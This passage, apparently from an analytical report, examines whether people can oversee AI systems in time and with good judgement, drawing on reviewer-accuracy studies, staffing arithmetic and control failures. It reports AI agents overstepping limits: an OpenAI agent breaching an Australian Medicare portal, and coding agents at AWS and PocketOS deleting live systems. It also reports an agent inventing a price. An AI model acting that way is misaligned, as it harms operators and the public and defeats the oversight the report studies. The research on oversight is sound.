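Knight lost an average of about $10 million a minute ($460 million over 45 minutes). At that rate, it would have lost roughly $51 million if it had disconnected the system after five minutes. This is an estimate, because the final loss depended on the prices at which Knight later got rid of the shares.

Knight's system traded so fast that it lost a lot of money each minute, but people determined how long it kept running. The SEC concluded that Knight's technology staff needed clear guidance on when to disconnect a malfunctioning system. The exchange that stopped trading for five seconds in May 2010 had decided in advance when to stop. So had another group at Knight, whose trading shut down automatically when losses on certain strategies passed a limit.

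Nobody had to understand the old program to see that the system should stop. Knight would have lost some business by disconnecting, but it could have looked for the cause without losing another $10 million every minute. Petrov could not safely pause to investigate, because doing nothing was also dangerous if the missiles were real.

### Two AI cases

AI systems can now solve in days problems that people have failed to solve in decades. On 8 September 2026, OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) presented a proof that the equations of fluid motion can break down, settling a question open for roughly 90 years. About 10,000 agents found the proof in 88 hours, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI claims 10,000 of its AI agents solved one of mathematics' hardest* (2026). Cole's *Openai Uses 10,000 Agents to Pursue Navier-Stokes Proof* (2026) reports that formal verification,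 in which a computer checks every step, took another 17 hours.

This was very fast for mathematics, but 88 hours left plenty of time for an interrupt. It is nearly 150 times as long as the 36 minutes in the example of the copied records. If OpenAI's staff had noticed something wrong on the first day, they could have met to discuss it, waited overnight and still stopped the agents before the end. A finished proof also has no effect until somebody uses it, so OpenAI could take as long as it liked to decide whether to publish.

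The agents worked too fast for people to follow. Ten thousand agents running for 88 hours produce 880,000 hours of activity, or about 440 years of full-time work for one person. Formal verification got round this because a computer can check that a proof is correct before any person understands it, but few other kinds of work can be checked this way. If the agents had spent four days designing a new AI model or reorganising a hospital, no program could have certified the result, and people might have needed months to understand it.

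In the other case, the agent's speed hardly mattered. In June 2026, an OpenAI agent breached a data portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The Australian government did not hear about it until September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable".

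Even if the breach happened on 30 June and the government heard about it on 1 September, nine weeks passed in between. The delay would have been almost as long if the agent had been a hundred times slower. If the agent took an hour to get in, the slower one would have taken about four days, and the government would still have waited about two months for news. Whether OpenAI was slow to notice the breach or slow to report it, the Australian authorities could not decide anything in the meantime. If the agent had copied patients' records, people could have misused them during those weeks.

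A government can't easily detect a loss of control by watching from outside. In *Signals in the Noise*, Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues (2026) studied whether investigators could detect an AI system outside human control from public evidence, such as internet records and conversations that users post. They think this is worth trying, but conclude that investigators can't detect a loss of control in real time or with high confidence from public evidence alone, because much of the best evidence is in companies' private logs. A duty to report breaches within a day or two would therefore have helped Australia far more than a faster decision process.

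The victim of an attack can sometimes act without waiting for a report, as Hugging Face did in July when it shut out OpenAI's agents without knowing whose they were.

### What people can do in seconds, hours and weeks

The kind of human authority that is feasible depends on how long people have before the harm is irreversible.

| Time available | Example | Feasible human authority |
|---|---|---|
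| Seconds | Shutting out a cyberattack | Limits set in advance, with human review afterwards |
| Minutes | Missile warning, runaway trading | An interrupt by trained staff who are already on duty |
| Hours | An agent that goes beyond its task | An interrupt by someone on call, who can investigate during the pause |
| Weeks | Training or releasing a model | Approval by a board or government, with outside advice |

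People cannot complete all five steps in a few seconds, however well they prepare. If an intruder can steal passwords in ten seconds, a program has to cut off the connection, and people can decide only what it may cut off and whether to restore the connection later. The table gives the time available for an interrupt, however, and many fast actions can wait for approval before they start. The database deletion at PocketOS took nine seconds, but delaying it until the following afternoon would have done no harm, so a gate would have worked. The time people take to decide is therefore a strong objection to human approval mainly when delay does harm, as it does in cyber defence.

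People can exercise authority over a system when they have only minutes to decide, but the arrangements are expensive. The missile-warning system had several staffed command posts, independent sensors and frequent practice, all to answer one question. Few companies will pay for this to supervise an AI office assistant. They could still afford to adopt the rule Knight lacked, which would have let whoever was present disconnect the system.

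When people have hours to decide, an organisation can manage with a person on call, a deputy and a working way to pause the agent. But the time available to intervene can be much shorter than the task. In December 2025 an Amazon Web Services coding agent received a routine request to fix a bug and chose to delete the live system and rebuild it, judging this the most efficient solution. Bollinger and colleagues report that this caused a 13-hour outage. A job like that may last all afternoon, but a supervisor who checks it every hour will be too late if one command does the damage between checks. The on-call person should be able to interrupt the whole job, and the deletion should need approval.

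An AI system's existing access can also shorten the time available. Luuk describes a "disaster waiting to happen", in which equipment capable of catastrophic harm already exists behind a narrow authorisation barrier. The system only has to get through that barrier, whereas discovering something new might have taken months and given people a chance to notice. It makes sense to add a second barrier that requires a person's approval, even if the system has behaved well for years.

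Decisions about training and releasing models leave weeks, which is enough time for all five parts and a second opinion. But the American order to suspend Fable 5, which came three days after its release, would have been useless if Anthropic had let people download the model. When a model can be downloaded, that time is available only before its release, so people have to approve it before then.

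### Whether AI research will use up the weeks

If AI systems do more of the research that produces their successors, people may have much less time between one model and the next. There is good recent evidence that progress has accelerated. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (2026), METR analysed OpenAI's published data on how well its models predict unseen text after their first stage of training. The error had fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 through 2025, although standard scaling laws would suggest a slowdown. OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), which contains the data, suggests that AI could conceivably bring many further advances in this kind of training in quick succession, as soon as 2027.

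AI may not have caused the acceleration. People may have found the better methods, or used AI only for the easier parts of the work. Google DeepMind reported in October that AI wrote most of its production code but had not significantly sped up its progress, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...* (2026). About 88 per cent of code changes still needed a person to steer them or contribute. Yet in an interview published on 29 November, the lab's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in its recent gains, as The News International reports in *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). The situation may have changed in the intervening weeks, or Kavukcuoglu may have been describing useful help that did not produce a measurable speed-up.

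The need for computing power is the main reason to expect some delay to remain. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, writes that better algorithms have driven most of the recent growth in what models can do, but that compute is still "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. An AI researcher may think of a new training method in a second, then wait weeks for a large training run to show whether it works. In Luuk's simulation, slow tests also held back even the most intelligent searchers.

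People have more time to decide about large training runs than about smaller ones. Developers can test many improvements on small models in hours and improve a finished model without repeating its longest stage of training. An approval requirement that covers only the largest runs might therefore miss a growing share of progress.

Faster research would not by itself make approval infeasible, because a new model can be held until people decide, just as a deletion can. Suppose a company produces a major new model every 120 days, and assessors need 60 days to examine one. They finish 60 days before the next model is ready. If AI cuts the interval to 30 days, two more models will be ready by the time the assessors finish with the first, unless the company has to wait for their verdict. If it does have to wait, the assessors still have their 60 days, but each day of waiting delays four times as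 much progress as before, so the company has a much stronger reason to ask for an exemption.

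## How well people judge AI actions in the time they have

A person who decides in time can still approve an action they should have refused. Researchers test for this by planting errors in an AI system's work and counting how many reviewers catch. In several recent experiments, reviewers missed most of the errors, often when they had plenty of time to look.

### One dangerous command among routine ones

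Before it made auto mode the default in Claude Code, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor and gave them coding work in a test environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not for what. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command. The command did not run, even if the tester approved it.

Of the testers, 143, or 13.6 per cent, refused the command. Auto mode, in which a second AI model reviews the agent's actions, blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89 per cent. The testers' refusals fell from about 17 per cent early in a session to about 5 per cent after 50 or more prompts, while auto mode did equally well throughout. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the fall comes from comparing different people at different points in a session, but approval fatigue is still the most natural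 explanation.

Anthropic's figures also show how much the testers would have added to the automated check:

| | Auto mode blocked it | Auto mode allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 |

Using both the testers and auto mode would have stopped 943 commands, only six more than auto mode alone. The testers added little because they refused only 5 per cent of the commands that auto mode allowed (6 of 116), compared with about 15 per cent of those it blocked.

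With a catch rate this low, review can cost more than it prevents in losses. In the earlier example of an approval gate, a $10 review by someone who caught half of the wrong actions prevented an average loss of $25. A reviewer who catches 13.6 per cent would prevent only $6.80, and one who catches 5 per cent would prevent $2.50.

The exact percentages probably don't carry over to ordinary work. The testers had none of their own code at risk, and programmers may read more carefully when the database is their own. But people who know they are being evaluated usually take more care. Anthropic also sells the alternative, auto mode, and used plainly dangerous commands in its test. Auto mode did far worse on the deliberately ambiguous tasks that Ji and colleagues gave it.

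Many Claude Code users had already stopped reviewing some of its actions. By June 2026, almost half of command-line users had written rules that let some commands run without a prompt, and a quarter of interactive sessions began with permission prompts switched off.

### Plans and single permissions

Claude Code users reject 39 per cent of the plans the agent proposes but only 3 per cent of its requests to carry out a single action. Anthropic takes the difference as a sign that people examine plans more closely.

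They may, but a rejection is not always a good judgement. A plan is a draft, and a programmer may turn it down because they prefer another design or forgot to mention something. Most single actions are harmless, so people should approve nearly all of them. To measure judgement, one has to know which items were bad and compare two rates:

share of bad items rejected − share of good items rejected

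Suppose 20 plans out of 100 are bad. A careful reviewer rejects 19 of the 20 bad plans (95 per cent) and 20 of the 80 good ones (25 per cent), so the reviewer's score is the difference, 70 percentage points. Another reviewer has the same overall rejection rate, 39 per cent, but picks the plans at random and scores about zero.

When asked for single permissions, testers refused 13.6 per cent of dangerous commands, and ordinary users refuse 3 per cent of all requests. The difference of about 11 points is only a rough measure of judgement, because the two groups were doing different work. People rejected 39 per cent of plans, which suggests that they read them, since someone who clicked through everything would not reject so many. But Anthropic planted no bad plans, so the figure shows that people disagree with plans more often than with single requests, not that they judge them better.

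A plan also cannot show what the agent will do when something goes wrong. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) cites research in which experienced developers treated an agent's plan as a "faithful proxy" for what it would do. At PocketOS, Crane would presumably have approved a plan for the routine task, because the agent deleted data only after it ran into trouble. Approving a plan is therefore a good way to catch a wrong aim, but not a bad decision the agent improvises later.

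### A reasonable process with a wrong answer

*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports that people also have trouble judging an agent's work after it has finished. Its three studies of a web-browsing agent each had 12 participants, all employees of a large technology firm. In the first study, participants asked the agent how much a family would save by buying annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium. Ten of the twelve completed attempts gave a wrong answer. In six attempts, the agent could not find the youth price and made one up. Three participants noticed, but none of them reached the correct total.

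The second study compared three ways of summarising a finished task: a flowchart of the agent's steps, a short text with links to the evidence, and a checklist of what the answer had to satisfy, with the assumptions the agent had made. When the answer was wrong, participants judged it correctly 39 per cent of the time with the flowchart, 52 per cent with the text and 65 per cent with the checklist. The tasks differed between displays, which may account for some of the gap, but participants' explanations suggest that the display also mattered. Those who accepted a wrong answer often wrote that the agent's process had seemed reasonable, although an agent can visit the right websites in a sensible order and still use the wrong price.

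For the third study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues built the checklist into a new display and compared it with the ordinary one. Half of the agent's answers were wrong, and participants had about five minutes for each. They judged 37 of 48 answers correctly with the new display and 35 of 48 with the ordinary one. Those who spotted an error took an average of 230 seconds with the new display and 271 with the ordinary one, although with so few people this difference could be chance. When participants missed an error, their confidence in the answer averaged 4.8 out of 7 with the new display and 3.6 with the ordinary one.

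One likely reason is that the checklist repeated the agent's own account. If the agent had wrongly recorded a requirement as met, the display showed a green tick beside it. The display that Hossain and colleagues tested used records kept by a separate program, and it did cut approvals of unsafe requests. A better layout helps people find information faster, but they also need information that does not depend on the agent being right.

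### Where checking breaks down

Reviewers can miss errors even when they put in effort. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 people each worked on six short Python tasks with an AI agent that wrote the code. The agent's code was correct in two tasks. In two others it failed the supplied checks, so the fault was obvious, and in the last two it had a defect that the checks did not detect. Participants were told that the checks covered only basic functionality, and they moved on when they were satisfied with the result.

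They fixed 28 of 71 hidden defects, or 39 per cent, but few of them had simply clicked through. The researchers traced how far each attempt got:

| Stage | Attempts, out of 71 |
|---|---|
| Did some checking beyond the supplied checks | 65 |
| Checked a risk specific to the task | 40 |
| Produced evidence of the defect | 35 |
| Recognised the defect | 30 |
| Fixed it | 26 |

Participants fixed the other two defects through less targeted checking. The largest drop comes between the first two rows, where people had to work out what might be wrong. In one task, the agent's code was supposed to total a customer's charges, but it ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Entering a charge and an equal refund would reveal this defect, because the balance should then be zero. Rerunning the supplied example or asking the agent to check its work might not. In five attempts, participants produced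 evidence of a defect but did not realise what it meant.

People rarely realised they had missed a defect. After missing one, they rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5 in 34 of 43 cases. An organisation therefore can't find its bad approvals by asking reviewers how sure they are.

Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they recognised the defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it. This does not prove that more time leads to better reviews, since anyone who finds a defect then spends time repairing it. Skill seemed to matter. Beginners fixed 17 per cent of hidden defects, intermediate programmers 39 per cent and advanced programmers 57 per cent, although there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. People with more experience of AI agents did no better than the rest.

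Reminding participants that the agent could fail helped for a while. After three tasks, they saw how their solutions had done, and their success rate rose from 28 per cent in the first round to 51 per cent in the second. They fixed 12 of the 24 hidden defects that came straight after an obvious failure, but only one of 11 when a correct task came in between. Only six people were in that second group, so the result is only suggestive. If it holds, a reliable agent's rare errors are harder to catch because people get so few reminders that it can fail.

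The experiment may overstate how well reviewers do in this respect, because the agent's code was faulty in two tasks out of three, far more often than most people would expect from a tool they use every day. But it may also understate how well they can do, since one participant admitted to trying less hard because the tasks "felt low stakes".

### When the adviser becomes unreliable

Following a machine's advice is often sensible. *High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to “cognitive surrender,” study finds* (Dolan, 2026) describes experiments on what psychologists call "cognitive surrender". People who adopted AI answers uncritically became more accurate when the AI was right and much less accurate when it was wrong. Relying on a machine when it is wrong is known as automation bias, which researchers first described in aviation, according to the review *Augmentation or erosion?*.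 People can follow a wrong suggestion, or overlook a problem because the system did not flag it.

The review's clearest example is an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 80 to 20 per cent among inexperienced radiologists, and from 82 to 46 per cent even among very experienced ones.

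A common proposal is to have people record their own judgement before they see the machine's. Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, tested this with 48 physicians, 18 of whom were medical students in their final year. Each classified 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal, with advice from an AI system whose stated accuracy was 96 per cent. The researchers lowered its actual accuracy from 90 per cent in the first ten recordings to 60 per cent in the second ten, 50 per cent in the third and zero in the last. Half of the participants saw the AI's advice first. The others gave their own answer first and could change it after seeing the advice.

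Participants' accuracy fell from 81 per cent in the first of four blocks to 58 per cent in the last, when the AI's advice was always wrong. In that block, participants who saw the advice first overruled it 65 per cent of the time, while those who gave their own answer first overruled it only 52 per cent of the time. The second group's initial answers did not become significantly less accurate over the four blocks, so some of them must have answered correctly and then changed their answer after seeing the advice.

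This was apparently because many participants doubted themselves when they disagreed with the AI. Their self-confidence began to fall before their trust in the AI did. After the experiment, only six of the 48 mentioned that the system had become less reliable, and only 18 did when the researchers asked directly about changes.

In the first block, the AI alone was right 90 per cent of the time, and people with its advice were slightly less accurate. In the later blocks, the AI performed badly, and people with its advice were somewhat more accurate than the AI alone but less accurate than people working without it.

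A hospital's AI system would be unlikely to go from excellent to useless within 40 patients. The blocks always came in the same order, and in the last one the researchers also paired each sound with the picture of a different recording, so nobody can tell which change caused the final drop. Participants also had no patient to examine. But they could replay each recording as often as they liked, so a shortage of time does not explain the result. Schlicker and colleagues suggest that hospitals and developers also watch for malfunctions, because they can see patterns across thousands of patients that a physician with one patient cannot.

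### What happens when people have more time

Few experiments directly vary how much time people have. People judge worse in a hurry, even without AI. In *The PERFORM Study*, trainee doctors in obstetrics and gynaecology got 73 per cent of questions right with unlimited time and 50 per cent under time pressure. The timed questions were harder, which explains some of the gap, but the trainees' timed score was still only 57 per cent after adjusting for difficulty. AI models' scores on the same sort of questions fell less, from 77 to 68 per cent.

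Researchers agree less about whether time pressure makes people rely more on AI. *Offloading Score* (2026) calls the evidence for this effect robust and uses it to check a new measure of reliance, on which programmers given one hour for a task should score higher than those given four. *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026) describes earlier findings as mixed, because people relied on automation less in some urgent situations.

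Their own experiment asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images. The experts did this alone and then, two weeks later, with an AI system's estimate, and they did half of the images under time pressure. A standard measure of how far advice moves someone is

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

If a pathologist first estimates 20 per cent, the AI estimates 40 and the pathologist settles on 30, the pathologist has moved 10 of the 20 points towards the AI's estimate, so the weight given to the AI's advice is 0.5. A weight of 0 means the person ignored the advice, and 1 means they adopted it completely. Using related measures, Rosbach and colleagues found that the AI's estimate counted for nearly as much as the expert's own. Under time pressure it counted for more, but still slightly less than the expert's estimate.

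In about 7 per cent of the assisted estimates, a pathologist who had been right without help switched to a wrong answer after the AI gave wrong advice. An answer counted as right if it fell on the correct side of 25 per cent, the proportion of tumour cells that direct DNA sequencing requires. Time pressure did not make these reversals more frequent, but it made the resulting errors larger. The AI still improved accuracy overall and reduced the harmful effect of time pressure. More experienced pathologists relied on it less. The study was small and covered a single task, but it suggests that relying on a machine under time pressure usually helps people, though it leads to larger errors when the machine is badly wrong.

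*Investigating the Effects of LLM Use on Critical Thinking Under Time Constraints* (Zhi, Kumar and Lee, 2026) reports that more time is useful only if people spend it thinking for themselves. The researchers gave 393 people either 10 or 30 minutes to read a set of conflicting documents and write an essay defending a decision. Some could use a chatbot throughout, some only in the first third of the time, some only in the last third, and some not at all.

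People who had the chatbot from the start wrote better essays when they had 10 minutes, but with 30 minutes, people who began on their own wrote better essays and remembered more of the documents. The extra 20 minutes helped those who began on their own a great deal but hardly helped the others. Participants' ratings of their own thinking barely differed between the groups, so they probably would not have noticed the problem.

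This seems to contradict the heart-sound experiment, where forming a view first did not help, but the difference may come from the tasks. Someone who spends 20 minutes with the documents before turning to a chatbot has reasons and evidence to set against its answer. A physician who has called a heart sound "normal" has little evidence to offer when a supposedly 96 per cent accurate system disagrees. Zhi and colleagues also measured essay quality, not whether people caught planted errors, so their result applies only indirectly to approving an AI system's actions. Still, it suggests that if a mandatory delay gives reviewers two weeks to examine a new model, they could spend the first week on their own tests, before they read the developer's assessment or ask an AI system to summarise the evidence.

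The best-known claim about very short reviews comes from the magazine +972, which reported in April 2024 that Israeli officers had sometimes spent about 20 seconds on a target suggested by an AI system, mainly to confirm that it was a man, before authorising a strike. The report relied on anonymous intelligence officers. The Israeli military disputed it, saying that it did not use AI to identify militants and that analysts had to examine each target independently. The figure is therefore testimony about some officers' practice and does not measure how the army as a whole chose targets. Even if it is accurate, we cannot tell from it how many mistakes the officers caught or what checks came before. In 20 seconds, though, an officer might confirm that a person is a man but could hardly weigh the evidence that he is a combatant.

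### How overseeing agents weakens the overseer

In 1983 the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described an "irony of automation". A machine takes over the routine work, and a person must step in when it fails. But doing that work kept the person skilled and aware of what was going on, so the more the machine can do, the less prepared the person is for the rare and difficult cases that remain.

Mitchell and colleagues conclude that, with AI agents, "oversight degrades the overseer". An agent produces plans, commands and explanations faster than anyone can read them, and its user also has their own work to do. The user starts to rely on shortcuts, such as trusting fluent writing or assuming that code is correct because it passed its tests. Because they no longer do the work themselves, they gradually lose the knowledge they need to notice when a shortcut fails.

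The agent may then get worse as well, because developers often train and evaluate AI systems on people's reactions to them. If tired users approve whatever looks tidy, and developers count those approvals as successes, training will favour confident summaries and simplified plans over work that stands up to scrutiny. This can happen without anyone intending it, since the approvals no longer measure what the developers wanted to measure.

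Mitchell and colleagues' position paper draws on other people's research rather than a new experiment, and the evidence is better for some of its claims than for others. Anthropic's testers refused fewer dangerous commands later in a session, but that looks like a loss of attention, which a night's sleep might restore. Lost skill would take much longer to rebuild, and detecting it would mean following the same people for months. So far, much of the evidence is self-reported. One interviewee told Dissanayake and colleagues, "my coding skills are getting rusty because I generate everything from AI". Bollinger and colleagues interviewed 14 experts and concluded that operators review an agent less critically as it proves useful, and gradually give it authority they never meant to hand over.

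Mitchell and colleagues propose many remedies. Before approving an action, a reviewer might have to record their own view or say what evidence would change their mind. Software could group related actions so that people review them together, and automatically check anything that needs no judgement. Employers could schedule breaks, rotate staff between tasks and have them regularly do the work without AI. They could also drop productivity targets that punish careful review, and make sure the person who approves an action does not profit from it.

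Other remedies monitor the reviewers. If they spend less and less time on each request while approving as many as before, they have probably stopped reading. An employer can also plant known errors, as airports do with images of weapons, and give a break or more training to anyone who misses them. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that this is workplace surveillance, and that an employer could use the results against staff.

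The experiments support some of these ideas more than others. Planted errors look promising, because people in the coding study caught more hidden defects just after an obvious failure. But the effect seemed to fade so fast that an employer might have to plant errors often. If fatigue explains the results for Anthropic's testers, breaks should help too. Recording their own view first did not help the physicians, at least when that view was a single word. Mitchell and colleagues want organisations to combine several remedies because they do not expect any one to be enough. Breaks, rotation and planted errors also have the advantage of not relying on reviewers to notice their own fatigue.

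People may not adapt to agents in the way they learned how far to trust search engines. Mitchell and colleagues argue that a search engine gives people a page to judge, whereas an agent asks them to authorise an action in the middle of a long plan. The finding that experienced users of agents caught no more defects than others is modest evidence for this argument. Better explanations may not solve the problem either. In the third study by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, clearer explanations mostly made people surer of their mistakes.

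### Rare decisions with time to prepare

In nearly all of these experiments, one person judged a series of small items in a few minutes each, with little at stake. For decisions of that kind, the results are bad enough that a company should not count human approval as a serious safeguard unless it has measured how many bad requests its own reviewers refuse.

A board that decides whether to release an AI model may meet a few times a year, so approval fatigue should matter much less. It can take weeks, consult specialists and commission its own tests. In the coding study, most failures began when people did not work out what to test, and a team with a week is much more likely to work that out than a programmer with six minutes. The officers who doubted the false missile alarm of 1979 within a minute had independent sensors and constant practice, both of which Anthropic's testers lacked.

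Higher stakes do not reliably make people better judges. In *Raising the Stakes* (2025), participants who faced higher stakes deferred more to AI advice when it was wrong, although this was only a trend. *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making* (2024) found that pressure could improve or worsen people's use of advice, depending on the conditions. Laboratory stakes are also tiny compared with those of releasing a dangerous model.

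The members of a board may all rely on the same report from the developer, and a new model may fail in a way nobody has thought to test for. Because the board rarely makes decisions, its members also get few chances to learn from their mistakes, whereas an airport screener gets feedback on every planted weapon.

Researchers could test this directly by giving several experienced teams a week to examine an AI model and decide whether to release it. Some models would be sound and others would have a hidden fault, and the researchers would count both the faulty models that teams approved and the sound ones they refused. Half of the teams could work only from the developer's evidence, while the rest ran their own tests. The experiment would be expensive, but it would cost far less than finding out after a real release that reviewers could not tell sound models from faulty ones.

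## How many decisions people can review

A company that runs 1,000 AI agents gets 1,000 requests for approval an hour if each agent asks just once. If a careful review takes five minutes, those requests fill an hour for about 83 people:

reviewers = agents × requests per hour × share escalated × minutes per review / 60

1,000 × 1 × 1 × 5 / 60 ≈ 83

Those people would have to work without a break. If staff worked 40 hours a week, the company would need about 350 to cover every hour, including nights and weekends. The objection from scale is that people may have the right to decide, enough time for each decision and good judgement, and still be far too few to review all the decisions.

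If an automated filter escalates only one in a hundred of the 1,000 requests made each hour, ten reach a person. Reviewing them takes 50 minutes, so one reviewer is enough, but safety then depends heavily on the filter. Suppose five of the 1,000 requests are dangerous, the filter escalates four of them, and the reviewer refuses two. The other three go ahead, two because the reviewer approved them and one because the filter didn't escalate it.

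That is still better than having 83 people review everything and refuse only 13.6 per cent of the dangerous requests, as Anthropic's testers did. They would stop fewer than one of the five on average. But if one dangerous action an hour goes unseen, 24 go ahead every day, and a better reviewer would not prevent any of them.

### Seventy people for 3,000 cars

The robotaxi company Waymo already works roughly like this. Its cars drive themselves and send a question to remote staff when they need help. According to Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026), about 70 staff are on duty at any time for a fleet of 3,000 cars, or one for every 43. If every car sent one question an hour, Waymo would need 50 staff if each question took one minute to answer, and 250 if each took five. Nobody outside the company can tell how close it is to the limit of what its staff can handle. Seven makers of self-driving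 vehicles answered a US senator's questions about remote staff, but none disclosed how often those staff step in, according to Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026).

An average also does not show what happens when many cars ask for help at once. In December 2025 a power cut hit nearly a third of San Francisco and put many traffic lights out. Waymo's cars treat a dark light as a four-way stop, but sometimes ask a person to confirm that it is safe to go. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions that day, but that their requests backed up and slow answers added to the congestion. Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving cars quoted in Fortune (2025), called it an "operational management failure" and did not think the cars' software had failed.

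If 1,000 cars request confirmation within the same minute and each answer takes 30 seconds, 70 people need about seven minutes to clear the queue, which is a long time for a car to block a junction. Waymo introduced these requests when it had far fewer cars. Its main remedy was to give the cars more information about power cuts so they could cross dark junctions "more decisively", which presumably means with fewer requests.

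### Turan's tiring reviewer

The staffing arithmetic treats the hundredth review of the day as no worse than the first. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, models a reviewer who is completely reliable up to a certain number of reviews and then gets steadily worse. If ℓ is the number of reviews so far and C is the reviewer's capacity, the chance of catching a dangerous action is

r(ℓ) = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, ℓ − C))

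With a capacity of 25, reliability at the 60th review is 1 − 0.02 × 35 = 0.30. It reaches its lowest value, 0.2, at the 65th review and stays there.

Turan applied this to 125 actions by coding agents, most of them deliberately hard to judge. A filter made of fixed rules and a language model gave each action a risk score, and actions that scored above a threshold went to the simulated reviewer. A dangerous action could get through because the filter didn't escalate it or because the reviewer was too tired to catch it. Lowering the threshold reduces the filter's misses but increases those caused by the reviewer's fatigue.

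| Reviewer's capacity | Safest share to escalate | Danger let through at that share | Danger let through if everything is escalated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 reviews | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 reviews | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 reviews | 72% | 22% | 39% |

A routine review uses up attention the reviewer will need later. Past the reviewer's capacity, each extra review lowers the reliability of every later one by 0.02, until reliability reaches its minimum. If ten dangerous actions are still to come, an extra review now means that 0.2 more of them get through on average, so it is worth doing only if it has more than a one in five chance of stopping a dangerous action.

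This was a simulation with no human reviewers. Turan assumed the fatigue curve and acknowledges that the result follows from it. A reviewer who tired more slowly, or recovered after a break, might do best by seeing everything. Real reviewers also make mistakes when they are fresh. The testers in Anthropic's experiment refused fewer dangerous commands late in a session, which supports the direction of the curve but not its numbers. The 64 per cent figure would not carry over to ordinary work, because Turan labelled two-thirds of the actions as dangerous. The best share to escalate is probably much lower when most requests are harmless.

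Turan also used AI stand-ins for reviewers to test whether people would agree on what is dangerous. Three AI personas, one cautious, one pragmatic and one strict about compliance, labelled the same 125 actions. The pragmatic one called 87 safe and the cautious one only 45. Their agreement was 0.52 on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is complete agreement. People might agree more or less than that, but a filter can hardly escalate the right actions if its owners can't agree on which actions it should escalate.

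### What users do with too many prompts

Many Claude Code users have responded to the number of approval prompts by skipping some of them. By June 2026, almost half of command-line users had written rules to do this, and Anthropic found that the share was rising by about five percentage points every five weeks. Five per cent of the rules allowed any command, and another 43 per cent allowed whole programming languages such as Python, which is nearly as broad because an agent can write a Python program to do almost anything. Sixty-two per cent of users had at some point bypassed the prompts or clicked "don't ask again" for commands.

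Running the agent in a sealed workspace is a safer way to avoid approval prompts than switching them off, but Anthropic notes that users have to configure the workspace for each new capability. Switching off the prompts takes a moment, so a company that relies on an approval gate should find out how many of its employees still have one. Auto mode ignores the broadest rules that let the agent act without a prompt.

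Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* describes an Anthropic study of millions of interactions, in which experienced users approved fewer individual steps but interrupted the agent more often. Interrupting takes much less of their attention than approving each step, but it works only if they notice the problem in time.

For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 experienced developers, 12 of them from one large technology company, and found a similar mixture. The developers restricted the agent beforehand, planned the work with it, watched it run and reviewed the result. They aimed for oversight that was efficient rather than perfect. When the agent's code was hard to review, some treated passing tests as a guarantee that it was correct. This saves a lot of time, but it would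 have missed the hidden defects that Dissanayake and colleagues planted, which the supplied checks did not detect.

### How much review a set reliability takes

The filter in the opening example escalated one request in a hundred. Whether a company can manage with so little review depends on how reliable the work has to be and on how well the system can tell when it is wrong. Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *READY or Not*, measured this for 16 AI systems that audit medical records. One question was whether an intensive-care patient had developed a kidney injury within 48 hours of a CT scan. Each system worked through 750 cases and gave its confidence in each answer. Answers below a chosen level of confidence would go to a clinician. The reliability of the whole arrangement is

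R = c × a + (1 − c) × h

where c is the share of answers accepted without review, a is the accuracy of those answers, and h is the clinician's success rate on the rest. The researchers assumed that h was 0.9 and did not test any clinicians.

Working alone, Anthropic's Sonnet 5 was right 72.5 per cent of the time and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 was right 72.8 per cent of the time. The researchers then asked how much review each system needed before they could be 95 per cent confident of at least 76 per cent reliability. Sonnet 5 needed a clinician for 29.6 per cent of cases and GPT-5.4 for 39.2 per cent, because Sonnet 5's stated confidence was a better guide to its mistakes. About 84 per cent of the answers accepted from Sonnet 5 were right, so its overall reliability was

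0.704 × 0.84 + 0.296 × 0.9 ≈ 0.86

This figure is well above 76 per cent because the researchers left a margin for error. Without one, fewer than half of the arrangements they tried met their targets on new cases. Gemini 3.1 Pro gave only five different confidence levels, which made its answers so hard to sort that it met the target only when a clinician reviewed every case. To meet a target of 85 per cent, every system needed clinicians to review more than 90 per cent of cases.

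If 1,000 cases arrive an hour and each takes five minutes to review, Sonnet 5 would need about 25 reviewers and GPT-5.4 about 33. Meeting the 85 per cent target would take at least 75, close to the 83 or so needed to review every case.

The assumption about clinicians matters just as much. If they resolved only half the cases sent to them, none of the 16 systems would have reached even the 76 per cent target. The cases they receive may also be harder than average, because the system was unsure about them.

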